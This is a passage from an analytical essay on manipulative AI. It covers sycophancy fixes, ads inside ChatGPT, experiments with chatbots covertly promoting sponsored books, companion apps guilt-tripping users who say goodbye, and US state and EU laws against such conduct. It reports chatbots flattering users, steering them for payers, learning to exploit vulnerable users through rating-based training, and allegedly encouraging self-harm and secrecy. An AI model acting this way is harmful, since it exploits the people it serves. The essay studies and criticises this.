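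OpenAI has since corrected similar behaviour in other models. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which give users a reason to keep talking. On 29 October 2026, the day the new Model Spec appeared, it made the version of GPT-6 that free users receive less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The company was thus still removing flattery from released models 18 months after the incident, despite a rule against it and tests designed to find it. OpenAI did not explain what caused either behaviour, so they may be unrelated to user ratings.

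### How much designers control

Designers choose the reward signals, decide how much each one counts, write the rules and can withdraw a model within days. But they do not choose what the model learns, and they find out only by testing it. A team can therefore build non-manipulation into a product only to the extent that it can detect manipulation.

The way these failures happened suggests some precautions. A company could use thumbs-down clicks to find conversations worth investigating without rewarding the model for thumbs-up. It could judge new versions by a measure that wasn't used in training, such as whether people still endorse the advice a month later. It could also report test results separately for lonely, ill or heavy users, although it would have to collect sensitive information to identify them.

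A company could also test for targeting by comparing answers to matched users, as in the health assistant example. Williams and colleagues tested a model from the 2% experiment this way, with users who differed in little except character. The model encouraged the vulnerable user's harmful behaviour and gave the independent user appropriate advice. Choosing which differences to test is difficult because the model may have learned to respond to a clue that no designer thought of. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the same kinds of conversations that were used in training. Usually only the developer has those conversations, so outside auditors could not run this check without its help.

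## Advertising in chatbot answers

Being able to find manipulation in a product helps only if the company wants to remove it. Klenk assumes that someone does, if only because regulation gives them a reason. Advertising makes this assumption less plausible, because advertisers pay the company to influence the same people its chatbot advises.

ChatGPT began showing advertisements on 9 February 2026, at first only in the United States. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Microsoft had begun to flag ads in its chatbots by 2024, according to *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's Claude still had no ads in early 2026, according to the guide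 *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*.

### OpenAI's promises

Only adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, see ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- **Answers:** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.
- **Appearance:** Each ad carries a "sponsored" label and stands apart from the answer.
- **Targeting:** OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.
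- **Exclusions:** During the test, OpenAI shows no ads to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics.
- **Control:** Users can manage personalisation and delete their ad data. People on the free plan can refuse ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

The privacy promise restricts what advertisers learn, but OpenAI can use what people tell ChatGPT to choose which ads they see. It may also use information from outside the current conversation, depending on the user's country and settings, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company has also added tools for reaching chosen groups of customers and measuring what people do after they click an ad. Advertisers can now optimise campaigns for business goals such as sales.

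Vulnerable people can still see ads when a chatbot keeps them out of conversations about sensitive topics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI publicised good results for WeightWatchers and a wellness brand. OpenAI may have followed its own rule, since a weight-loss ad could appear beside a conversation about recipes, but the person asking for recipes may have an eating disorder.

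### How ChatGPT selects an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that produce answers. Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Further checks cover relevance and compliance with OpenAI's policies, and an auction sets the price and position. The ad then appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

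OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Such an auction typically multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second company wins and pays about $2.50. This gives users some protection, because a company with an irrelevant product has to bid much more to win. But an ad for an overpriced shoe is still relevant to a conversation about shoes. OpenAI aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but that aim doesn't settle what happens when their interests conflict.

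Separate software is a stronger safeguard than telling one model to ignore who is paying. But it would not stop the company from training the answering model towards a commercial goal, and outsiders have little information to judge by. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that OpenAI plans no reports on individual prompts. Withholding this information protects users' privacy but makes the system harder to audit.

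Researchers could still run a partial version of the outside audit that Velez and colleagues propose, by asking a chatbot the same shopping questions from free and ad-free accounts and counting how often each brand comes up. Differences between the models on the two plans might distort the comparison, so researchers should also check whether a brand comes up more or less often after it starts advertising.

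### Experiments with paid persuasion

Two experiments that *AI Watchdog* cites show what could happen if a company did sell influence over its answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Some used a search engine, and the rest a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose one in five books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

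| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

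The accuracy figures include participants who noticed no bias, who are scored as zero. When there were no labels and the chatbot was not instructed to hide the persuasion, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias.

Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, which OpenAI promises not to do. The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's current ads, but better evidence of what an advertiser might pay for if OpenAI dropped that promise.

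The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have helped, since the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would leave about half of people choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is slightly less reliable because the researchers tested the labels in a second experiment, a few weeks after the first.

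Labels may have had so little effect because they identified the sponsored books without revealing that the chatbot had undersold the others. The models described sponsored books warmly and at length, while adding caveats to the others or giving them a flat sentence or two. They rarely invented facts, but some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had undersold the alternatives, although the model may have undersold them more with people who were already easy to persuade.

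Participants could then swap their book for $1. Roughly a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. That most of them still kept it is limited evidence that the persuasion did little harm, because they could only choose between that book and a dollar. Tarsney's test would require letting them compare the books again with better information.

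In the other experiment, Werner and colleagues gave 528 people in the United Kingdom ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then asked which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour one novel subtly, without lying. About 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had favoured the other one. This figure compares assistants favouring opposite novels, so the effect relative to a neutral assistant would be smaller, perhaps around half.

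About 61% of participants noticed the steering, but it still significantly affected their choices. The share was probably that high because the researchers had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers picked two similar novels so that few people would have a strong preference. Shoppers who know what they want may be harder to steer.

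The *AI Watchdog* experiment partly supports this. Participants followed 29.3% of suggestions that favoured a brand, compared with 77.0% of those that came with flattery. The researchers suggest that people could see the bias more easily because the chatbot named two options side by side. A shopping assistant that always showed such a comparison might therefore protect users better than one that only added a label.

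### Three requirements for a shoe recommendation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for road-running shoes that fit wide feet and cost less than $100. A small brand's $80 shoe fits her best, but a larger brand pays the chatbot's maker to favour its $98 shoe, which is a little narrow. The chatbot could do this without saying anything false, by praising the larger brand's cushioning for a paragraph and then adding that the $80 shoe "may suit some runners, though reviews are mixed".

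A design team could respond with any of three requirements.

| Requirement | What the user sees | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Label the answer | The same answer, marked "Sponsored" | The slanted comparison |
| Separate the advertisement | An answer, with a marked ad for the $98 shoe below it | The ad's content and targeting, and any undisclosed payment for the answer |
| Forbid payment from affecting the answer | An answer that recommends the $80 shoe, if the chatbot judges well | Bias that no one paid for, and ads elsewhere on the screen |

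The label would be more useful to her if it stated that the larger brand had paid for the recommendation and that a cheaper shoe fits wide feet better. But, as with DISARM's tags, a company that knows this could correct the answer instead of labeling it.

Separating ads from a chatbot's answers lets users ignore the ads. The ads need their own rules, because a clearly marked ad can still contain a false claim that only two items are left. Separation also doesn't guarantee independent answers, since a company could sell influence over them as well as ad space. OpenAI promises both separation and independent answers, but a company that adopted only separation could truthfully say that it labels all its ads.

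Only the third requirement deals directly with the paid answer, but how it applies depends on what counts as payment. Werner and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which they worry could bias users towards certain news sources. They add that a model may favour some products because those products appear more often in its training data. This could put the small shoe brand at a disadvantage even if no one had paid for the answer.

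A company could obey the rule for every brand and still let advertising shape the conversation. If it rewarded the model for conversations that attract valuable ads, the model might learn to answer a question about getting fit by suggesting new shoes. No brand would have paid for that answer, but the user might have done better to start walking in the shoes she owns. A strict version of the requirement would therefore cover training goals and follow-up questions as well as brand recommendations. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* similarly proposes separating recommendations from commercial objectives, with independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour.

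### Free access and acceptable payment

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free and cheap access, which is a serious benefit. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, many of whom could not afford a subscription. Losing a tool they use for study or work would probably hurt them more than seeing a labelled shoe ad. Advertising can also introduce people to products they would not otherwise find, including those of small companies that few people write about.

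The same arrangement means that people who cannot pay receive most of the commercial influence. Letting free users refuse ads helps, although those who refuse get fewer messages. If separate ads can pay for free access, the need to fund it does little to justify slanted answers. OpenAI reports that by the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. This shows that a company can earn a lot from advertising while promising to keep it out of the answers, though it doesn't show whether the ads cover the cost of free use.

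A paid recommendation need not be manipulative. A chatbot could first pick out every shoe that meets a user's needs, ignoring payment. The brand behind one of those shoes could then pay for a marked place below the answer, where a short text gives the shoe's width, price and main drawback. The influence would be open, and the user would probably still endorse her purchase after comparing the alternatives. The recommendation could also meet the indifference criterion, provided the company chose this format to show her reasons and would keep it even if a vaguer, more exciting text sold more shoes.

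How the company is paid also affects its incentives. If every shoe shop paid the same commission, the company would have no financial reason to prefer one brand, but it would still earn nothing when the best advice was for the user to keep their old pair.

### The motive to keep the promise

OpenAI has a commercial reason to protect its answers, because people may stop asking ChatGPT for advice if they think advertisers control it. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested slightly put off its users. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed them. These are the company's own figures, and the low dismissal rate could mean that people like the ads or that they have stopped noticing them.

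Concern for users' trust is a weaker motive when users cannot detect persuasion. Few of the book buyers noticed it, so a company that sold influence discreetly might lose little trust until someone exposed it. OpenAI also needs to satisfy advertisers, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) offers them a chance to be useful in moments that "shape decisions, and lead to purchase". According to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Their views changed as the cost of running the models grew faster than revenue.

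OpenAI's promises also differ in how long they are meant to last. The company lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", but it limited the exclusions for minors and sensitive topics to the test period and said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

Klenk's assumption therefore seems reasonable for the most obvious abuse, selling the answer itself, but less so for subtler influence that users would not notice and advertisers would pay for. There, a company may need the outside pressure that Klenk mentions. Werner and colleagues cite a precedent from 2002, when the US Federal Trade Commission gave search engines guidance on avoiding deception after results and advertising had become harder to tell apart. They want similar guidance for chatbots and research into tools that auditors could use to detect steering.

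## Companion chatbots and US state law

Most companies that make companion chatbots earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that several popular companion apps often press users to stay when they say goodbye. US states have begun to ban such behaviour towards children, in laws that resemble lists of design requirements.

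### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which gives the software a last chance to change their minds about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

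The researchers audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged 59% manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai, 14% for Chai and none for Flourish. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

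The researchers had expected Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to behave differently. It shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app is not enough to tell whether its purpose, its legal form or something else made the difference.

Two experiments then tested the tactics on American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral or a manipulative reply, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In the second, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the neutral reply.

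| Tactic and example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| **Leaving too soon:** "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98* | 48 |
| **Neglect:** "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93* | 70* |
| **Pressure to answer:** "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46* | 60* |
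| **Fear of missing out:** "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60* | 43 |
| **Restraint:** the companion grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59* | 74* |
| **Ignoring the goodbye** | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The hint of something more to say kept people longest, for an average of 98 seconds compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. It also caused no detectable backlash, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore have reason to keep it.

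Staying longer is not a harm in itself. Anyone who hears "one more thing" is likely to ask what it is, and a chatbot with something useful to add would get the same response. People's reasons for staying are better evidence of manipulation, because they did not expect to enjoy the conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to answer back after the other tactics. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. The user repeated that they were leaving in about 75% of them and was polite in 43%. One person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" after their companion described grabbing their arm.

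Another experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect does not depend on a long attachment. None of the experiments included children or people who had used a companion for months.

The audit also cannot show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training or from developers' instructions, and whether designers know about them. These questions matter less under Klenk's indifference criterion, because a reply like "I exist solely for you" gives the user no reason to stay, whatever its source.

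### The pattern across twelve states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

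All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Ten add duties towards minors, which usually include reasonable measures to prevent sexual content, emotional dependence, and rewards for heavy use. Several laws also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

Disclosure, the most common rule, would probably do little about manipulative goodbyes. Participants in the farewell experiment knew from the start that their companion was an AI system, and many still stayed. An "AI-generated" label also made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test of political persuasion.

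### Three laws compared

Three laws show how far states have moved beyond disclosure. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, is the oldest. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or SB 5, became law in May 2026. New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, followed in October. The New York law among the twelve is a separate one that requires reminders and crisis referrals, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*.

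| | California SB 243 | Connecticut SB 5 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots covered** | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Those with human-like responses that can sustain a relationship, with many exceptions | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language, except some narrow tools |
| **People protected** | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | All users, with extra duties if the company has reason to believe a user is under 18 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company has not checked |
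| **Restricted features** | Suicide and self-harm content; for minors, sexually explicit images and encouragement | For minors, manipulative ways of prolonging use, romance, encouraging harm and discouraging them from seeking help | Twelve features, including flattery, emotional appeals, personal opinions and claims of human feelings |
| **Disclosure** | A notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a human; minors always get one, with reminders every three hours | A notice if users could mistake it for a human, either permanent or repeated (hourly for minors, every three hours for adults) | None added to the earlier New York law |
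| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who can sue** | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general only | The attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation plus damages |

SB 243 does less to prevent manipulation than its legislative history suggested. The bill addressed "emotional manipulation risks", according to one California Legislature analysis, and an earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive use, according to another. The enacted law contains no such ban, and a companion chatbot could use all six farewell tactics on a child without violating it.

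California has since passed a stronger law, SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, they must also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Parents can change these settings. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, and public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

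The new law also requires companies to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and to undergo independent audits. The first audits of existing products are due by January 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption may cover many companies that specialize in companion chatbots, including some of those in the farewell study.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new safeguards don't start until July 2027. Unless another rule fills the gap, children in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

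### Reasonable measures and outright bans

No developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a guilt trip, so it matters how a law treats occasional failures. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them. Connecticut requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards". New York forbids features that produce a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, even if the company tried to prevent it.

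In May, Tobey and colleagues at the law firm DLA Piper (2026) quoted wording that is not in Connecticut's enacted law. It would set a still stricter rule, barring anyone from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" the listed harms. Their account of which chatbots the law covers does not match the enacted text either, so they were probably working from an earlier version of the bill.

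Almost any language model can produce a guilt trip in some conversation, so a ban based on capability rather than usual behavior could keep minors from using nearly all companion chatbots, including those that usually behave well. Companies would then have a strong reason to exclude minors and little reason to make their products better for them.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot carefully, but the chatbot still answers three of 10,000 goodbyes from teenagers with a guilt trip. The company has probably complied with SB 1119 if its tests and safeguards were sound. In Connecticut, whether it complied depends on what the rest of the industry does, and that would be a weak standard if it meant the usual practice of the apps in the audit. In New York, the attorney general might seek up to $75,000 if each of the three replies counted as a violation.

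It is uncertain whether New York's law works this way. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, considers it unclear whether one unexpected reply would be enough. A company could argue that a rare mistake is not a "design feature".

### Manipulation, flattery, simulated feeling and time

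Connecticut comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Its law prohibits companion chatbots from engaging minors through any "manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction", and lists eight techniques. One is simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account. This technique closely matches what De Freitas and colleagues found, though lawmakers may not have relied on their study.

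The law does not define manipulation beyond this list, and FPF's *SB 5 in Five* notes that it also leaves "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined. Klenk's objection to intention-based definitions applies to the word "intended", because a company could say that nobody intended the guilt trips its model had learned in training. A separate clause partly addresses this problem by forbidding companies to optimise engagement in ways that disregard the other rules.

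New York mostly lists prohibited outputs, regardless of their purpose, so investigators can find many violations by reading a chat log, without proving what the company intended. But the list also covers harmless and even helpful remarks. For example, "I think you should tell a teacher about the bullying" could count as a personal opinion, although it gives a child good advice and sends them to another person for help.

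The states differ most clearly on flattery. New York bans any flattery of minors, while Connecticut bans "excessively praising" them to prolong a conversation. SB 1119 covers praise disproportionate to the context. The qualified rules allow a chatbot to tell a child that an essay has improved, but someone has to judge how much praise the essay deserved. A company can also fail to notice excessive flattery in its own tests, as the April 2025 ChatGPT update showed.

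Rules on simulated feeling are easier to apply. Designers can prohibit a chatbot from telling a child that it feels lonely, and reviewers can usually recognise such a claim. These rules remove a common means of manipulation, but they also cover innocent uses, such as a character in a story who says she is happy.

Ordinary code can enforce time limits, with no need to assess what a chatbot says. The limits cap the total effect of a product that keeps children talking, whatever tactics it uses. But they do not stop manipulation within the permitted hour, and the farewell study found that five minutes of conversation was enough for manipulation to work.

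The most effective farewell tactic, a message such as "I want to say one more thing," fits none of these categories well because it contains no flattery or expression of sadness. Connecticut could treat it as a statement designed to discourage a break, and California could try a similar argument under SB 1119, but a company could dispute both. New York's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, and might need to do so to cover this tactic clearly.

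Adults get little of this protection. For them, these laws mainly require disclosure and a response to suicidal thoughts, so a companion chatbot can make an adult feel guilty about leaving without breaking them. Yet the farewell experiments tested only adults. Children may well be more susceptible, but De Freitas and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Objections and replies

Business groups object that the laws will take useful tools away from young people. The Business Council of New York State said S9051B "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, fears young people will lose tutoring and coding tools. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had raised a similar concern when he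 vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. He argued in his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, that young people cannot prepare for a world full of AI if the law prevents them from using it.

New York's law restricts features but does not forbid children from using chatbots, so "ban" is too strong a word if companies can make their products comply. They may not be able to do so reliably. The law exempts tools for research and technical assistance only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant that a teenager uses for homework is not exempt. Some companies may decide that serving minors is not worth the risk.

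Memory is the best example of a useful feature that the law may remove. Brinsa describes a case from FPF in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York restricts the use of personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, so the chatbot might not be allowed to warn the child. SB 1119 handles this better because its default memory limits do not apply to information needed for a child's safety.

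Supporters reply that voluntary protection has failed. Tech Oversight Project (2026) reported that more than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, and stressed that the industry had not written it. The farewell study partly supports their argument, since five of the six apps used pressure unnecessarily. It gives less support to banning opinions or memory because it did not test them.

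Vague wording is a related concern. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes FPF's Justine Gluck asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In FPF's example, again from Brinsa, a chatbot says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. A regulator might see that reply as harmless support or as the kind of flattery the law bans. New York's attorney general can issue rules to clarify such cases, but companies have only about two months between the law's signing and its taking effect.

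Age checks create a different trade-off, between protecting minors and preserving adults' privacy. In New York, a company must give every user the restricted version until it has established that they are an adult, and it cannot rely on the user's word alone. Adults therefore have to reveal something about themselves to get the full product. To limit what they reveal, the law requires companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the data after the check, with exceptions for legal requirements. SB 1119 lets a company skip the check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. Connecticut's standard is less intrusive, but a teenager who convincingly poses as an adult may get no extra protection.

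Companies also complain that state laws differ. *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require hourly reminders for minors, while California and Oregon require them every three hours. That difference is easy to manage, because a company could use the hourly interval everywhere. It is harder to build one product for both New York, where an output can break the law, and California, where the quality of the company's precautions matters more. A federal law could set a single standard, but Levy reports that Congress has done little, while President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Without state laws, there may be no rules until Congress acts.

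Free speech may be the most serious legal objection. Tech:NYC says that New York's vague wording raises concerns under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The objection is probably stronger for some of the twelve features than for others. A rule against telling children that software is alive prevents a false belief, while a rule against anything framed as an opinion restricts much more speech. If a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest can remain in force.

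### Lawsuits and changes to products

States and families have also sued under other laws. In October 2026, eight states accused OpenAI of violating their consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Arizona alleges that the chatbot presses teenagers for personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. If proved, the conduct Arizona alleges would be plainly manipulative, and New York's new law specifically addresses it by banning encouragement of secrecy.

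The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, has also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT brought up suicide twelve times as often as he did and made his suicidal thoughts seem normal. De Freitas and colleagues cite disputes over two specialist companion companies, one in which a mother blames a Character.ai chatbot for her son's suicide and another involving Chai after a man's suicide.

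These are allegations, and most concern encouragement of self-harm rather than attempts to keep people talking, but they show that a state can act without a law written for companion chatbots. Specific rules mainly make a case easier to prove, because a prosecutor can point to a forbidden kind of reply instead of proving that the chatbot was unfair or deceptive in general.

In response to the states' lawsuits, OpenAI said that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The company's own account does not show how much ChatGPT's behaviour changed. Published audit results for companion apps, like those in the farewell study, would be better evidence.

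Companies should also make such changes carefully. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions similar to grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. A child who has spent a year with an affectionate companion might be distressed if it suddenly denied having any relationship with them, even though the new behaviour was more honest. A gradual change with a clear explanation would probably be kinder, but New York's law provides no transition period after 1 January.

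Researchers could measure the laws' effects by repeating the farewell audit before and after the rules take effect, using accounts that the apps treat as belonging to minors. They should also test adult accounts and accounts in states without such laws, since companies may change their products everywhere or only where they have to. They should look for new tactics as well. If guilt trips disappeared but more companions began hinting that they had one more thing to share, the companies might have complied with much of the law while keeping the most effective tactic.

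## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union bans harmful manipulation of people of any age by almost every kind of AI system, whereas the US laws mostly protect children and list particular things that a chatbot may not do. The ban is part of Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers only manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a company can still manipulate its users in less harmful ways without breaking it.

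### The wording of Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) with the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both apply to companies that put an AI system on the EU market and to organisations that use one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's article series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed for broader wording.

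| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| **Behaviour** | The objective or effect of materially distorting it | The same |
| **Decision** | An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a choice the person would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
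| **Harm** | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

The ban applies only if all the conditions are met and there is a plausible causal link from the method to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The Act does not define most of these terms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) provide the fullest official explanation, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

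### Techniques and intentions

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for viewers to notice. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information, such as a chatbot imitating a relative's voice to run a scam. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that objectively have that aim. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses.

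The ban can apply even if people know about the influence, because they may still be unable to resist it. It could therefore cover cases that the hidden-influence test misses, such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel. Like the criteria Kenton and colleagues proposed, the ban's description of manipulation is broad and could also include harmless influence. The Act relies mainly on the harm condition to exclude it.

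The Commission says the ban can apply even when nobody meant to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. It notes that an AI system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because using them earns good ratings from people, regardless of what its developer wanted. The ban can therefore cover cases that Klenk found definitions based on intention miss.

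The Commission states in its guidelines that the ban does not require an intention to cause significant harm either, although the legal blog Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) interprets them as requiring one.

A company has a defence if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and the company had taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain where incidental behaviour ends. Making a user feel guilty once in a million conversations would presumably qualify. But if a chatbot does so regularly because training rewarded the results, the behaviour is hardly incidental, even though nobody planned it.

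The Commission treats factual errors in a similar way. A chatbot that invents facts may not count as deceptive if its maker has warned users about this and added safeguards, provided the chatbot isn't intended for sensitive settings such as health or elections.

### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The Commission borrows from EU consumer law to interpret the condition about behaviour. An authority only has to prove that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, not that it did. It normally considers the likely effect on the average member of the group that the system affects. The Court of Justice has also held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way. A similar argument could apply to the shopping chatbots that undersold every book except the sponsored ones.

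Assessing a system's effect on the average user can miss manipulation if the system manipulates only a few people, as one model that Williams and colleagues trained did. To account for this, the Commission lets authorities examine the effect on specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

An authority also has to consider what people would have decided without the technique. Experiments that include a neutral chatbot for comparison, such as the one by Sabour and colleagues, provide better evidence of this than the Gemini studies.

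The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission looks at its severity, its cumulative effect, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long it lasts or whether it is reversible. Encouraging suicide clearly qualifies. A companion app that makes people emotionally dependent might also qualify if that could lead to suicidal behaviour. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not qualify.

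Article 5(1)(b) makes cases involving some groups easier to prove, because authorities do not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and systems that simulate emotion and lead children into unhealthy attachments. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under this provision because anyone may experience it. A case about a lonely adult and a companion chatbot would therefore usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

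### Lawful persuasion
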